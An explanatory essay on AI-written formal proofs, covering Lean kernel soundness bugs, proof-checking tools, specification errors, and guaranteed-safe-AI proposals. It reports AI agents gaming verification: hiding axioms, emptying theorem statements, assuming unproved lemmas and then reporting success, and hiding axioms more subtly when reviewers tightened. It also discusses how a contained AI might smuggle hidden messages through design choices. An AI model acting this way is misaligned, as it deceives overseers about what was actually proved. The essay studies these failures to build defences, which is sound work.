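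Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, later explained what had happened in an account that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had a different bug, which nanoda's developer had fixed a week earlier. In the part that Lean's kernel didn't check, the proof contained an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

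On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

Three days from publication to repair is fast, but the circumstances were favourable. Kumar wasn't trying to fool anyone for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two formal methods specialists, he used the disproof to help launch his company, and anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. A disproof of a famous conjecture also attracts experts at once. A false proof that a program handles its memory correctly would surprise nobody, and might never be examined closely.

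Lean's notes for 10 August list five definite soundness bugs, including the two above, and a possible sixth. In September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. Each needed a deliberately constructed input, so people who check only their own honest work were unlikely to run into them.

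### Cheating without breaking the kernel

Meta's ATLAS project, which formalized 26 textbooks, shows how agents can get bad work approved even when the kernel works correctly. Some agents wrote Lean and others reviewed it, and most ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* that the writers hid axioms deep in the code, weakened statements, and put `sorry` into helper lemmas so that the theorems above them looked finished. Some replaced a difficult object, such as a manifold (a kind of curved space), with an oversimplified definition that other theorems then relied on. When the reviewers became stricter, the writers hid their axioms more subtly.

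The team gave its agents a list of six kinds of cheating to avoid and to look for. The crudest keeps a theorem's name but empties its statement:

```
theorem bezout_theorem : True := by trivial
```

Bézout's theorem is about how many times two curves meet, but this version states only that "true" is true, so Lean is right to accept it. A subtler trick is to build the theorem's conclusion into the definition of the objects it is about, so that nothing is left to prove. Listing the axioms the proof uses would not reveal this trick.

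To catch such tricks, the team mapped which statements relied on which and flagged ten suspicious patterns, such as a proof that just returns one of its assumptions. Reviewers had to compare each statement with the textbook and ignore the writer's explanations. Three AI judges then graded the result. The system counted 2,855 of 4,007 textbook statements as successfully formalized.

Mathematicians who inspected one of the books found most of it solid, but its last two results depended on axioms the agents had added. One lemma also assumed a formula it should have proved. The reviewers concluded that "the hardest statements are not formalized faithfully". This is worrying because an agent has the strongest incentive to cheat where an honest proof is hardest to find. In June, Meta (2026) still listed working with Lean experts to prevent cheating as one of its next steps.

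### What each check catches

Lean's reference manual treats any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The weakest is the pair of blue ticks that Lean shows in the editor beside a proved theorem. These can appear even when a lemma the theorem relies on contains `sorry`.

Listing a theorem's axioms exposes such gaps, because Lean records each gap as an axiom, and it also exposes some bugs outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a fake proof, with blue ticks, that is short enough for a screenshot. Lean can speed up a calculation by running compiled code and trusting the answer. For one function that handles text, the compiled code and the function's logical definition gave different answers, which amounted to a contradiction. The axiom list exposed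 the trick because it included an axiom for trusting compiled code, in addition to Lean's three standard axioms.

A Lean file can run its own code while Lean compiles it, and this code can change how Lean reads the rest of the file. A hostile file could make one theorem look like another, or add a theorem that the kernel never checked. A tool called lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel in a separate process. This catches theorems that skipped the kernel, but it assumes that the stored files are well formed and that the hostile code hasn't already taken over the computer.

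Lean's *Comparator*, the strictest of these tools, deals with both problems. A person writes a trusted copy of the statement in a file that the AI can't change. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. It then checks that the theorem and every definition in its statement match the trusted copy, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The emptied version of Bézout's theorem would fail the first check, as would a simplified definition of a manifold if the trusted copy contained the right one. Comparator doesn't check whether the trusted copy means what people intend.

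Comparator can accept an answer that doesn't solve the problem if the statement leaves a blank for the AI to fill in. Suppose the AI must decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false and prove its answer correct. It could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as its answer and prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when the hypothesis is true. According to the documentation, a person or another program must always review answers that fill in such blanks.

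Comparator also relies on its sandbox and, unless the user adds another checker, on Lean's kernel. Two of the bugs on the August list, including the Collatz bug, could therefore get past it.

Outsiders have to be able to run these checks, and doing so may require a large computer. Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) lists questions to ask about AI-written Lean, including whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked him to look at its Fermat proof, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox in case they contained something harmful, and his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He says nobody has yet run all his tests on many of the results OpenAI released in October, though he has no reason to expect failures.

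Strict checks are also slow. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, a tool for checking proofs in bulk, trusts Lean's environment in order to run faster. The company acknowledges that a creative adversary could exploit this, doesn't expect to fix it, and recommends slower tools for untrusted code. A developer who trains a model against such a fast check could reward the model for finding the loophole.

### When a second checker helps

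Anyone can write a kernel for Lean, and Lean's developers host a public site that compares them. Besides the official one in C++, there are nanoda and nanobruijn, both in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

Suppose two checkers each have a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw (the figures are made up). If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both have one is 1%. If the second programmer copied much of the first one's design, so that half of the first checker's flaws also appear in the second, that chance is at least 5%. The flaws recorded in 2026 include both shared and separate ones.

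| Flaw in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz bug, July | Free of it, but an old version had another bug that the same proof exploited | Had the same bug, because its authors had ported that part from the official kernel |
| Faulty reuse of earlier results, September | Rejected both known exploits | – |
| Missing check on what counts as a proposition, September | Accepted the false proof too | Believed to be free of it |
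| Memory error in Lean's runtime, September | Unaffected, because it doesn't use the runtime | Uses the same runtime |

Using several checkers protects less against an adversary than against honest mistakes, even when the checkers' flaws are unrelated. An honest mistake gets past two checkers only if it happens to hit a flaw in both, but an adversary can build a single proof that exploits a different flaw in each, as the Collatz proof did. The attack works only if every checker has a usable flaw at the same time and one proof can exploit them all. Each additional checker makes this harder, provided that it isn't a copy of another and that people keep it up to date.

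Checking a proof in a different proof assistant is a more independent test than checking it with another kernel for the same one. The proof of the xv6 operating system exists in both Rocq and Lean. If the theorem were false, each proof assistant would have to contain a flaw that its version of the proof exploited, unless the translation had changed the theorem.

### Proving the checker correct

A more ambitious defence is to prove that the checker accepts only what the rules of logic allow. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean for this purpose. The checker was the first complete alternative to the official kernel, runs 20% to 50% slower, and can check all of Mathlib. However, the proof of its correctness is unfinished, and one of the last gaps concerns the same complicated definitions that caused the Collatz bug. The proof is also written in Lean, so a flaw in Lean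 could in principle cause Lean to accept a false proof of the checker's correctness.

A simpler checker would be easier to verify. Joachim Breitner of Lean's development team has written a tool that translates complicated definitions into simpler ones before checking them, and it caught both exploits of one of the September bugs. In *Why not just use Lean?*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) defends an older design in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof. But if it doesn't keep the proof, a second checker has nothing to recheck. The older design can also contain mistakes. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, which uses that design, and in many other proof assistants.

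A verified checker would still depend on the logic being consistent. Hales points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore imply one in the extended set theory, which most mathematicians would find astonishing. The flaws of 2026 were programming mistakes, which are far more common than contradictions in a logic.

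### Will the flaws run out?

De Moura argues that the Collatz episode doesn't undermine the architecture. The bug was in Lean's implementation, not its theory, and the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. A fix for one of the bugs was already available, so independent checking still works for people who keep their checkers up to date. The official kernel is also small, and although an attacker can use AI to search it for bugs, its developers can do the same and fix what they find.

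But the trusted base is larger than the kernel. One of the September flaws was in the software that manages Lean's memory, and an attacker could use it to prove a false statement on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. Lean's developers also stopped supporting older versions of an outside arithmetic library, because bugs in them could make Lean accept false results. The operating system and the processor must also be trusted.

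*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues more broadly that proof assistants were built for honest users. It counts 83 reports, nine still open, of contradictions proved in Agda, another proof assistant. One reader replied that Lean's weakness came from a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty. The hardening work since July supports this reply, although it can't show how many flaws remain.

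Max and Thomas, the two specialists who wrote about the Collatz disproof, have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year of September 2026, someone publishes an incorrect AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it need at least 48 hours to discover that it is wrong. He expects this because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and Lean is an obvious place to train them. A model that had learned to defeat both the kernel and the AI systems monitoring it could probably fool many people too.

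Thomas, who reviews code for Mathlib, also expects more bugs and more cheating. But he thinks hacks are brittle and experts have many ways to expose them. For example, writing out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary Lean code produces an error before it reaches the kernel. Comparator's exported file is also inert, so people can examine a suspect proof without running any of the AI's code. He worries most about volume, because a small exploit that would be easy to find in a short file would be very hard to find in 100 million lines.

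Mathematicians could wrongly accept a proof for forty-eight hours with little harm, but a company might release a program minutes after its proof passes. Once developers fix a flaw in a checker, people can recheck old proofs to find which guarantees depended on the flaw, but they cannot undo what the programs did in the meantime.

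## Who makes sure that the right thing is being proved?

Even a flawless proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes its statement. People still have to decide whether the statement is the right one, and this fills more of their time as AI takes over the proving. In the security software project described in Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote one encryption scheme and proved it free of run-time errors with about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. The supervisor wrote no code or proofs and spent the time giving direction and reviewing results. Philipp concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing software to specifying it correctly. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London, uses the term "specification inversion" for the same problem, in which someone has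 to write a flawless specification of an AI-generated system before anyone can prove the system correct.

### Statements that miss their theorem

Mistakes can creep into even a one-line statement. Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog gives an example much like this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, since a statement can be well-formed without being true. Requiring a and b to be greater than 0 corrects the statement.

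Claiming too much in this way is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false version, and the failed attempts would eventually lead someone to the error. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a statement that claims too little is easier to prove than the real theorem. Suppose someone corrects the statement but accidentally requires a to be both greater than 0 and equal to 0. No number meets that condition, so the theorem applies to nothing and has a very short proof.

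Some statements are too long to check at a glance. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem classifies them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. By November 2026, Axiom Math had announced a formal proof of this theorem. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

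The proof is evidence that the definitions are right, because many wrong definitions would have made the theorem false. If the code for one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups might go unnoticed, because every finite simple group would still be on the list. An unproved statement doesn't have even this evidence behind it. For example, a recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

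Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main result. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results in October 2026, and by Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would be wrong about roughly one in eight of these papers.

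### Defects that the proofs missed

Every proof obligation in Philipp's project had a valid proof, yet the software contained defects. One was in its code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs covered only run-time errors, and this defect caused none. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the defect.

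Another defect was in SSH, a standard protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both computers derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

- The standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
- The agent's version: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The opening handshake doesn't use these keys, so it succeeded. But when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the first encrypted packet was wrong. Nobody had specified the order of the values, so no proof obligation covered it. Two copies of the agent's program could still have communicated with each other, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

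A specification of a program's results can also omit equally important properties. For example, a program may compute the right answer but leak a secret key through the time it takes. Philipp used separate tools to test for such leaks, because no proof about the answer could reveal them.

He suggests that standards bodies publish formal, machine-readable specifications alongside their prose. The FrodoKEM and SSH mistakes would then have shown up as failed proofs. But this only helps where a standard exists, and often there is only someone's loose description of what they want.

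### Testing a specification

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent formalization" for translating what a person wants into statements that a computer can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want one copy of each number, [1, 2, 3, 4], or only the numbers that appear once, [1, 3, 4]. AI models typically choose the first reading. If the user meant the second, a proof that the code correctly implements the first would be worthless.

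Formal specifications range from a few examples of correct behaviour to a complete description from which a program can be generated automatically. Only the user can say whether a specification is right. Lahiri proposes testing it on examples for which the user knows the correct output. The specification is sound on those examples if it accepts all the correct outputs. A program measures its completeness by altering those outputs and counting how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

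He applies this to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements common to two lists. The specification required that every element of the result be in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". The table shows how the specification performs on the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

| Output | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
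|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 3, 5] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification did not require the result to contain the elements common to both lists, so a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Automated tests found this error and several others that the human reviewers had missed.

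Such tests depend on the quality of their examples and alterations. If none of the altered outputs resembles the mistake that a real program makes, a weak specification will get a high score. Someone also has to supply the correct outputs. A system called TiCoder reduces that work by generating several candidate programs, finding inputs for which their outputs differ, and having the user pick the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written programs that they correctly judged from 40% to 84%. However, the tasks were small benchmark problems, and Lahiri lists the move to real systems as an unsolved problem, since these interact with other software and change over time.

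### Why harm is hard to define

Lahiri's tests rely on a user who recognises the right answer, but a safety specification for powerful AI has no single user. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to express society's limits on risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. They grade specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | What defines safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
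| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | A description in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal specifications that AI builds from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
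| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want in any context |

A rule that a program must never write outside a certain region of memory belongs at level 3. It can be written in one line: for every write, start ≤ address < end. The description of the processor already defines "write" and "address", and any run of the program either obeys the rule or breaks it.

The specification "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" has no such definitions to build on. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone has to find out what a neural network believes. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as a painful treatment with a small chance of success.

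Developers can use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a good proxy may fail once a capable system optimises for it. Suppose a hospital's specification counts a patient as harmed only if the medical record contains an adverse event. A plan could meet this specification by keeping patients healthy or by keeping worse records, and a prover searching for any plan that meets it may find one that worsens the records first. Because of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, a more capable AI needs a more accurate specification.

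A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrower properties that would be useful soon, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that AI hardware has a remote off switch. Each would rule out a specific danger without requiring a general definition of harm.

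Very cautious specifications have a different problem, which is that an AI can satisfy most prohibitions by doing nothing. David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, considers this paralysis the most likely way for his approach to fail. In his forum comments, he gives building robots that install solar panels as an example of a valuable task that people could probably specify without causing paralysis. The robots would not be allowed to injure animals or permanently alter existing structures, and could talk to people only from a tightly structured script.

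### Answers that leave nothing to choose

Even a good specification may leave a hostile AI room to do harm, because many designs usually satisfy it and the AI can choose among them. Choosing one of N acceptable designs can convey log₂ N bits of information, so a choice among 1,024 designs can convey ten bits. If a design has 8,000 unimportant details, each with two acceptable versions, the AI could use them to hide a message of about 1,000 characters, for instance to manipulate the engineers or instruct another AI.

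Dalrymple's solution is to accept only answers that the AI can prove to be unique. In Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, he describes asking a superintelligence in a sealed container to design a protective mask of a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, so people add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers that they don't really care about, such as having the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature. The ranking works like alphabetical order, with each criterion deciding only between designs that tie on all the earlier ones. The AI must then prove that its design x meets the requirements and that

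for every other design y that meets them, x ranks above y.

Only one design can satisfy this, so the AI's only choice is whether to hand it over. An earlier version of the idea appears in Paul Christiano's forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which requires a guarantee that only one message the AI could think of will pass the filter. The proof would have to stay in the container with the checker, because a theorem can have many proofs and the AI could hide a message in its choice of proof.

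Proving that a mask is the single best design is much harder than proving that it meets its requirements, because the AI has to rule out every other possible design instead of examining only one. The proposal therefore depends even more than ordinary verification does on proofs being easy to produce. It also can't make up for a bad specification. If people forget to require that the mask let its wearer breathe, the AI may correctly prove that an airtight mask is the single best design.

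When a design can't be proved to be the only option, Dalrymple suggested training the AI to avoid needless complexity and to choose with equal probability among equally simple designs. He expected this to reduce the risk of hidden messages to an acceptable level, and hoped to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. Such training would give weaker assurance than a proof that only one design was possible.

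### How much of the economy could use this?

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple estimates that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify precisely enough to leave only one possible answer. He doesn't give a calculation or list the tasks.

His earlier work contains similar-looking figures. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of his research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that rival AI developers might agree to use only AI with safety guarantees. One condition is that this would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. A chart puts the share that people then expected at 3% and the true share after a successful programme at 20%, although the appendix uses about 17% for the same point. These figures are assumptions in a simple game-theoretic model, not measurements. They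 are also shares of the profit from unconstrained AI rather than of GDP, so they can't support the later estimate.

Dalrymple observes in the interview that many well-defined problems are found in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, supply chains and drug manufacturing, which is an informal reason to think the share isn't tiny. But a well-defined problem may still have thousands of good solutions, and for the estimate to hold, people would have to write and audit enough tiebreakers to leave only one. The estimate is an expert's guess, and researchers could get a better figure by sampling paid tasks, having people try to specify each one this tightly, and adding up the value of those where they succeed.

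### Can AI write and audit specifications?

AI might do much of this work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to suggest and criticise specifications, and to find cases where two candidates differ. It can already do some of this. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. Another system translated prose standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, and a compiler used these to generate programs that are proved correct.

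When proofs take little effort to produce, specifications also become easier to test. If two people or models have each formalized the same requirement, a prover can try to prove the two versions equivalent. If they aren't, it can look for a case where they differ, and a person then only has to judge that case. A prover can also search for the least useful program that satisfies a specification. That search could have exposed GPT-4's mistake about common elements, and it would reveal that a frozen kernel satisfies the xv6 theorem.

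These checks lose much of their value if the same AI writes the program, the specification and the tests. An honest AI that misreads a standard may put the same misreading into all three, and the checks will still pass. Philipp admits that his project ran this risk and relied on independent programs such as OpenSSH to expose shared mistakes. He proposes having several independent agents work from the same standard and comparing the results. This would catch more errors, but models trained on much the same text may misread a standard in the same way.

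An AI may also weaken what it has to prove, as Meta's textbook agents did. When Philipp's agent could not prove some of the statements required for another encryption scheme, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After he forbade this, the agent began to exclude whole pieces of code from the proof. Exclusions could not be banned automatically because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded, so human review remained the safeguard. A deceptive AI could go further and write a specification with a loophole that it intended to use, then supply a valid proof.

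To prevent this, Dalrymple would keep the most capable AI away from the specification. People would draft it with the help of AI assistants no smarter than humans, and settle all questions about what is desirable at that stage. The contained superintelligence would then only have to prove that its plan meets the specification. How to write such specifications well is still under study, and one of the guiding questions of ARIA's programme is now how people and AI can write and review formal work together.

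Under this division of labour, people can ask the superintelligence only for things whose specifications they can reliably audit. Dalrymple makes this a condition for using a contained superintelligence at all. A specification that runs to thousands of lines, like the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, would meet the condition only if someone checked it.

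## Can proofs reach the physical world and large neural networks?

A proof about a physical system holds in reality only as far as its world model is true, even if people have audited the specification carefully. For engineered systems such as power grids, it may be possible to write a model that is cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to be useful. Making proofs easier to produce would then help a lot. Nobody knows how to write such a model for a human body or an open-ended conversation. Large neural networks present a different problem, because their developers know every weight exactly, but the available proofs about these networks are either far too long to compute or too weak to be useful.

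### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models |
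| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, perhaps written with AI help, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the fundamental laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

One system can combine strong models of its own machinery with weaker models of the society around it. People are the hardest part to model, so the framework lists everything a person might do rather than predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. A model of a pedestrian might allow movement in any direction at up to three metres per second. Anyone can read and check such a model, but a car that must be safe whatever the pedestrian does will drive very cautiously.

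Better theorem proving would help most with the step from level 3 to level 4, because the claim that one model soundly simplifies another is a theorem. It would help little with level 3, which mainly requires experts' time.

### Bounds in place of forecasts

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson first objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had formally verified its onboard software, but no proof ruled out a failed landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer.

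Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. She wants a "sound overapproximation", a model that allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps some things it never does.

Suppose a car is travelling at 19 to 21 metres per second, and its brakes reduce its speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. A car with speed v and deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), so this one needs at most 21²/10 = 44.1 metres. Proving this limit doesn't require knowing the exact speed or predicting where the car will stop.

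The same reasoning answers another of Dickson's objections, that nobody can measure the starting conditions of a complex system in enough detail. He points out that a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data, while a guarantee often needs just an upper limit on some quantity.

But the limits have to be right. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it could then need 110 metres to stop. An engineer could assume this weaker braking all year round, but a car that had to stay 110 metres from any obstacle would be useless in a town. A prover can easily derive either distance, but someone has to find out how slippery roads get, so better theorem proving does little to solve this problem. Similarly, only tests exposed the errors in the xv6 proof's model of the computer.

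Hatfield-Dodds doubts that useful models of this kind exist for the problems that matter. In the discussion under Ammann's post, he called the claim that they are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration. They disagree about whether a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to permit useful action. The answer probably differs by domain, so success with a power grid would be little evidence that such a model is possible in biology.

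Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor, a program that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. She mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that was trained in simulation, where the hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. A model with three extra springs was good enough. Nobody has proved a limit on that model's error, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors, but says that one would be pointless if people had a real guarantee. He is right that a monitor weakens the claim, because the guarantee is then that the system is safe if the model is right or the monitor detects the error in time.

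### Guarantees over short periods

Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers with a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simple one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the simple controller could still rescue the system after the next few steps, not that the advanced one is safe indefinitely.

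Suppose the car from the example above has a speed limit of 21 metres per second and is 100 metres from a stationary lorry. An opaque AI drives, and every half second a checker either lets it continue or applies the brakes. In half a second the car travels at most 10.5 metres. After five steps it is at least 47.5 metres from the lorry, which is enough because the brakes can stop it within 44.1 metres. A sixth step could leave only 37 metres, so the checker brakes after the fifth. The argument works for any driver, including a hostile one, as long as the AI can't interfere with the brakes or the checker.

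For systems that can stop safely, this largely removes the objection. Other systems have no safe state to return to. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and nobody can recall a virus after releasing it. These systems require proofs that cover longer periods, and better provers would make such proofs easier to produce wherever the model stays accurate for that long.

### Where nobody has a good model

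Dickson argues that most of the AI threats people fear are too complex to model. He says that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann replies that checking safety can be an easier problem. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. The calculation for each pair would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. The check would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and it covers only infection, so DNA that codes for a toxin would need a different check. Ammann admits that her wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current capabilities.

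Commenting on the same post, Steve Omohundro suggested leaving biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would decide which DNA sequences are safe, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine can't make any others. This is much easier than proving each sequence safe for humans, because the world model only has to describe the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it. Better provers would help directly with that proof, but the board would still have to approve every new sequence before the machine could make it.

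Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, even setting aside the difficulty of defining harm. She recommends it for well-understood systems without chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the charge that the world is too complex. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it can do only if it predicts the world well. If such an AI is possible, they argue, so is an accurate enough world model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The AI's knowledge might also be spread across billions of weights, in a form that no expert could audit.

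### Help from AI, and the machine in front of you

Ammann also disputed Dickson's prediction that AI would transform modelling too late to matter. She expected ordinary AI assistants to help much sooner by drafting parts of a model, suggesting changes and finding surprising consequences that reveal mistakes. People would still write the final models and audit them, so that a deceptive AI couldn't slip in a false assumption.

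The specifications that agents drafted for xv6 support her, but those agents started from an official description of the processor, and few physical systems have a comparable one. In his 2026 interview with Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said there was still no world-modelling tool from his former programme that anyone could try, though he expected useful ones by the end of 2027. He also thought that auditing a formal version of the relevant science might take many thousands of AI-assisted scientists, or even hundreds of thousands. More capable AI in general would ease this work, but skill at theorem proving helps with only part of it, such as finding contradictions between two models.

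Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a machine matches the one the proof describes. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a customer who uses an AI over the internet never sees the machine. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, running on hardware that people can trust hasn't been tampered with. AI could help prove the cryptographic protocol and the chip's design correct, but someone would still have to check that the factory made the chip as designed.

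### Joining small models into large ones

Dalrymple's own plan starts from explicit scientific laws that people can read. He told Cognitive Revolution that scientific theories tend to be simple even when the machines built on them are extremely complicated. Physicists have also tested their theories at energies and sizes far beyond anything that affects infrastructure. An AI's design and proof could therefore both be incomprehensible, as long as the proof rests on assumptions that scientists can check.

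A world model of this kind might support a proof that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%, even though it isn't a simulator and couldn't forecast the weather in 15 years' time. The proof could use neural networks if it also bounded their errors. For example, a network might produce a candidate solution to the equations of fluid flow, and a checker could measure how nearly the candidate satisfies them, which is much easier than solving them. However, small errors can grow over time, so the proof would also have to bound that growth, which is hard in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere.

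To cover a whole power grid, people would have to combine many small models. The main method is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component promises to behave well as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, reduce such a promise to two rules:

- If the component is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state is also safe.
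- If the component is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee.

Suppose a cooler supplies water to a battery. Every minute, the water's temperature w moves halfway towards the room's temperature r. The battery's temperature T moves halfway towards w, and the battery's own heat then adds 10 degrees.

| | Cooler | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | r is at most 20°C | w is at most 20°C |
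| Temperature after one minute | (w + r)/2 | (T + w)/2 + 10 |
| Guarantee | w is at most 20°C | T is at most 40°C |
| Check at the limit | (20 + 20)/2 = 20 | (40 + 20)/2 + 10 = 40 |

Both components stay within their limits if they start within them. The cooler's guarantee is the same as the battery's assumption, so the battery never exceeds 40°C as long as the room never exceeds 20°C. Nobody had to analyse the two together. If someone replaces the cooler, they only have to check that the new one also keeps the water at or below 20°C. The savings grow quickly as systems get larger. Ten components with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ joint states, but if people can check each component separately, they have only 10,000 states to check.

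The reasoning is harder when components depend on each other than when they form a chain like the one above. If the battery also powers the cooler, each is safe only if the other is. The proof then has to go forward in time, showing that if both are within their limits now, both will be a minute later. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta draw this distinction between circular cases and chains in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020), and add that designing the contracts is much harder than using existing ones.

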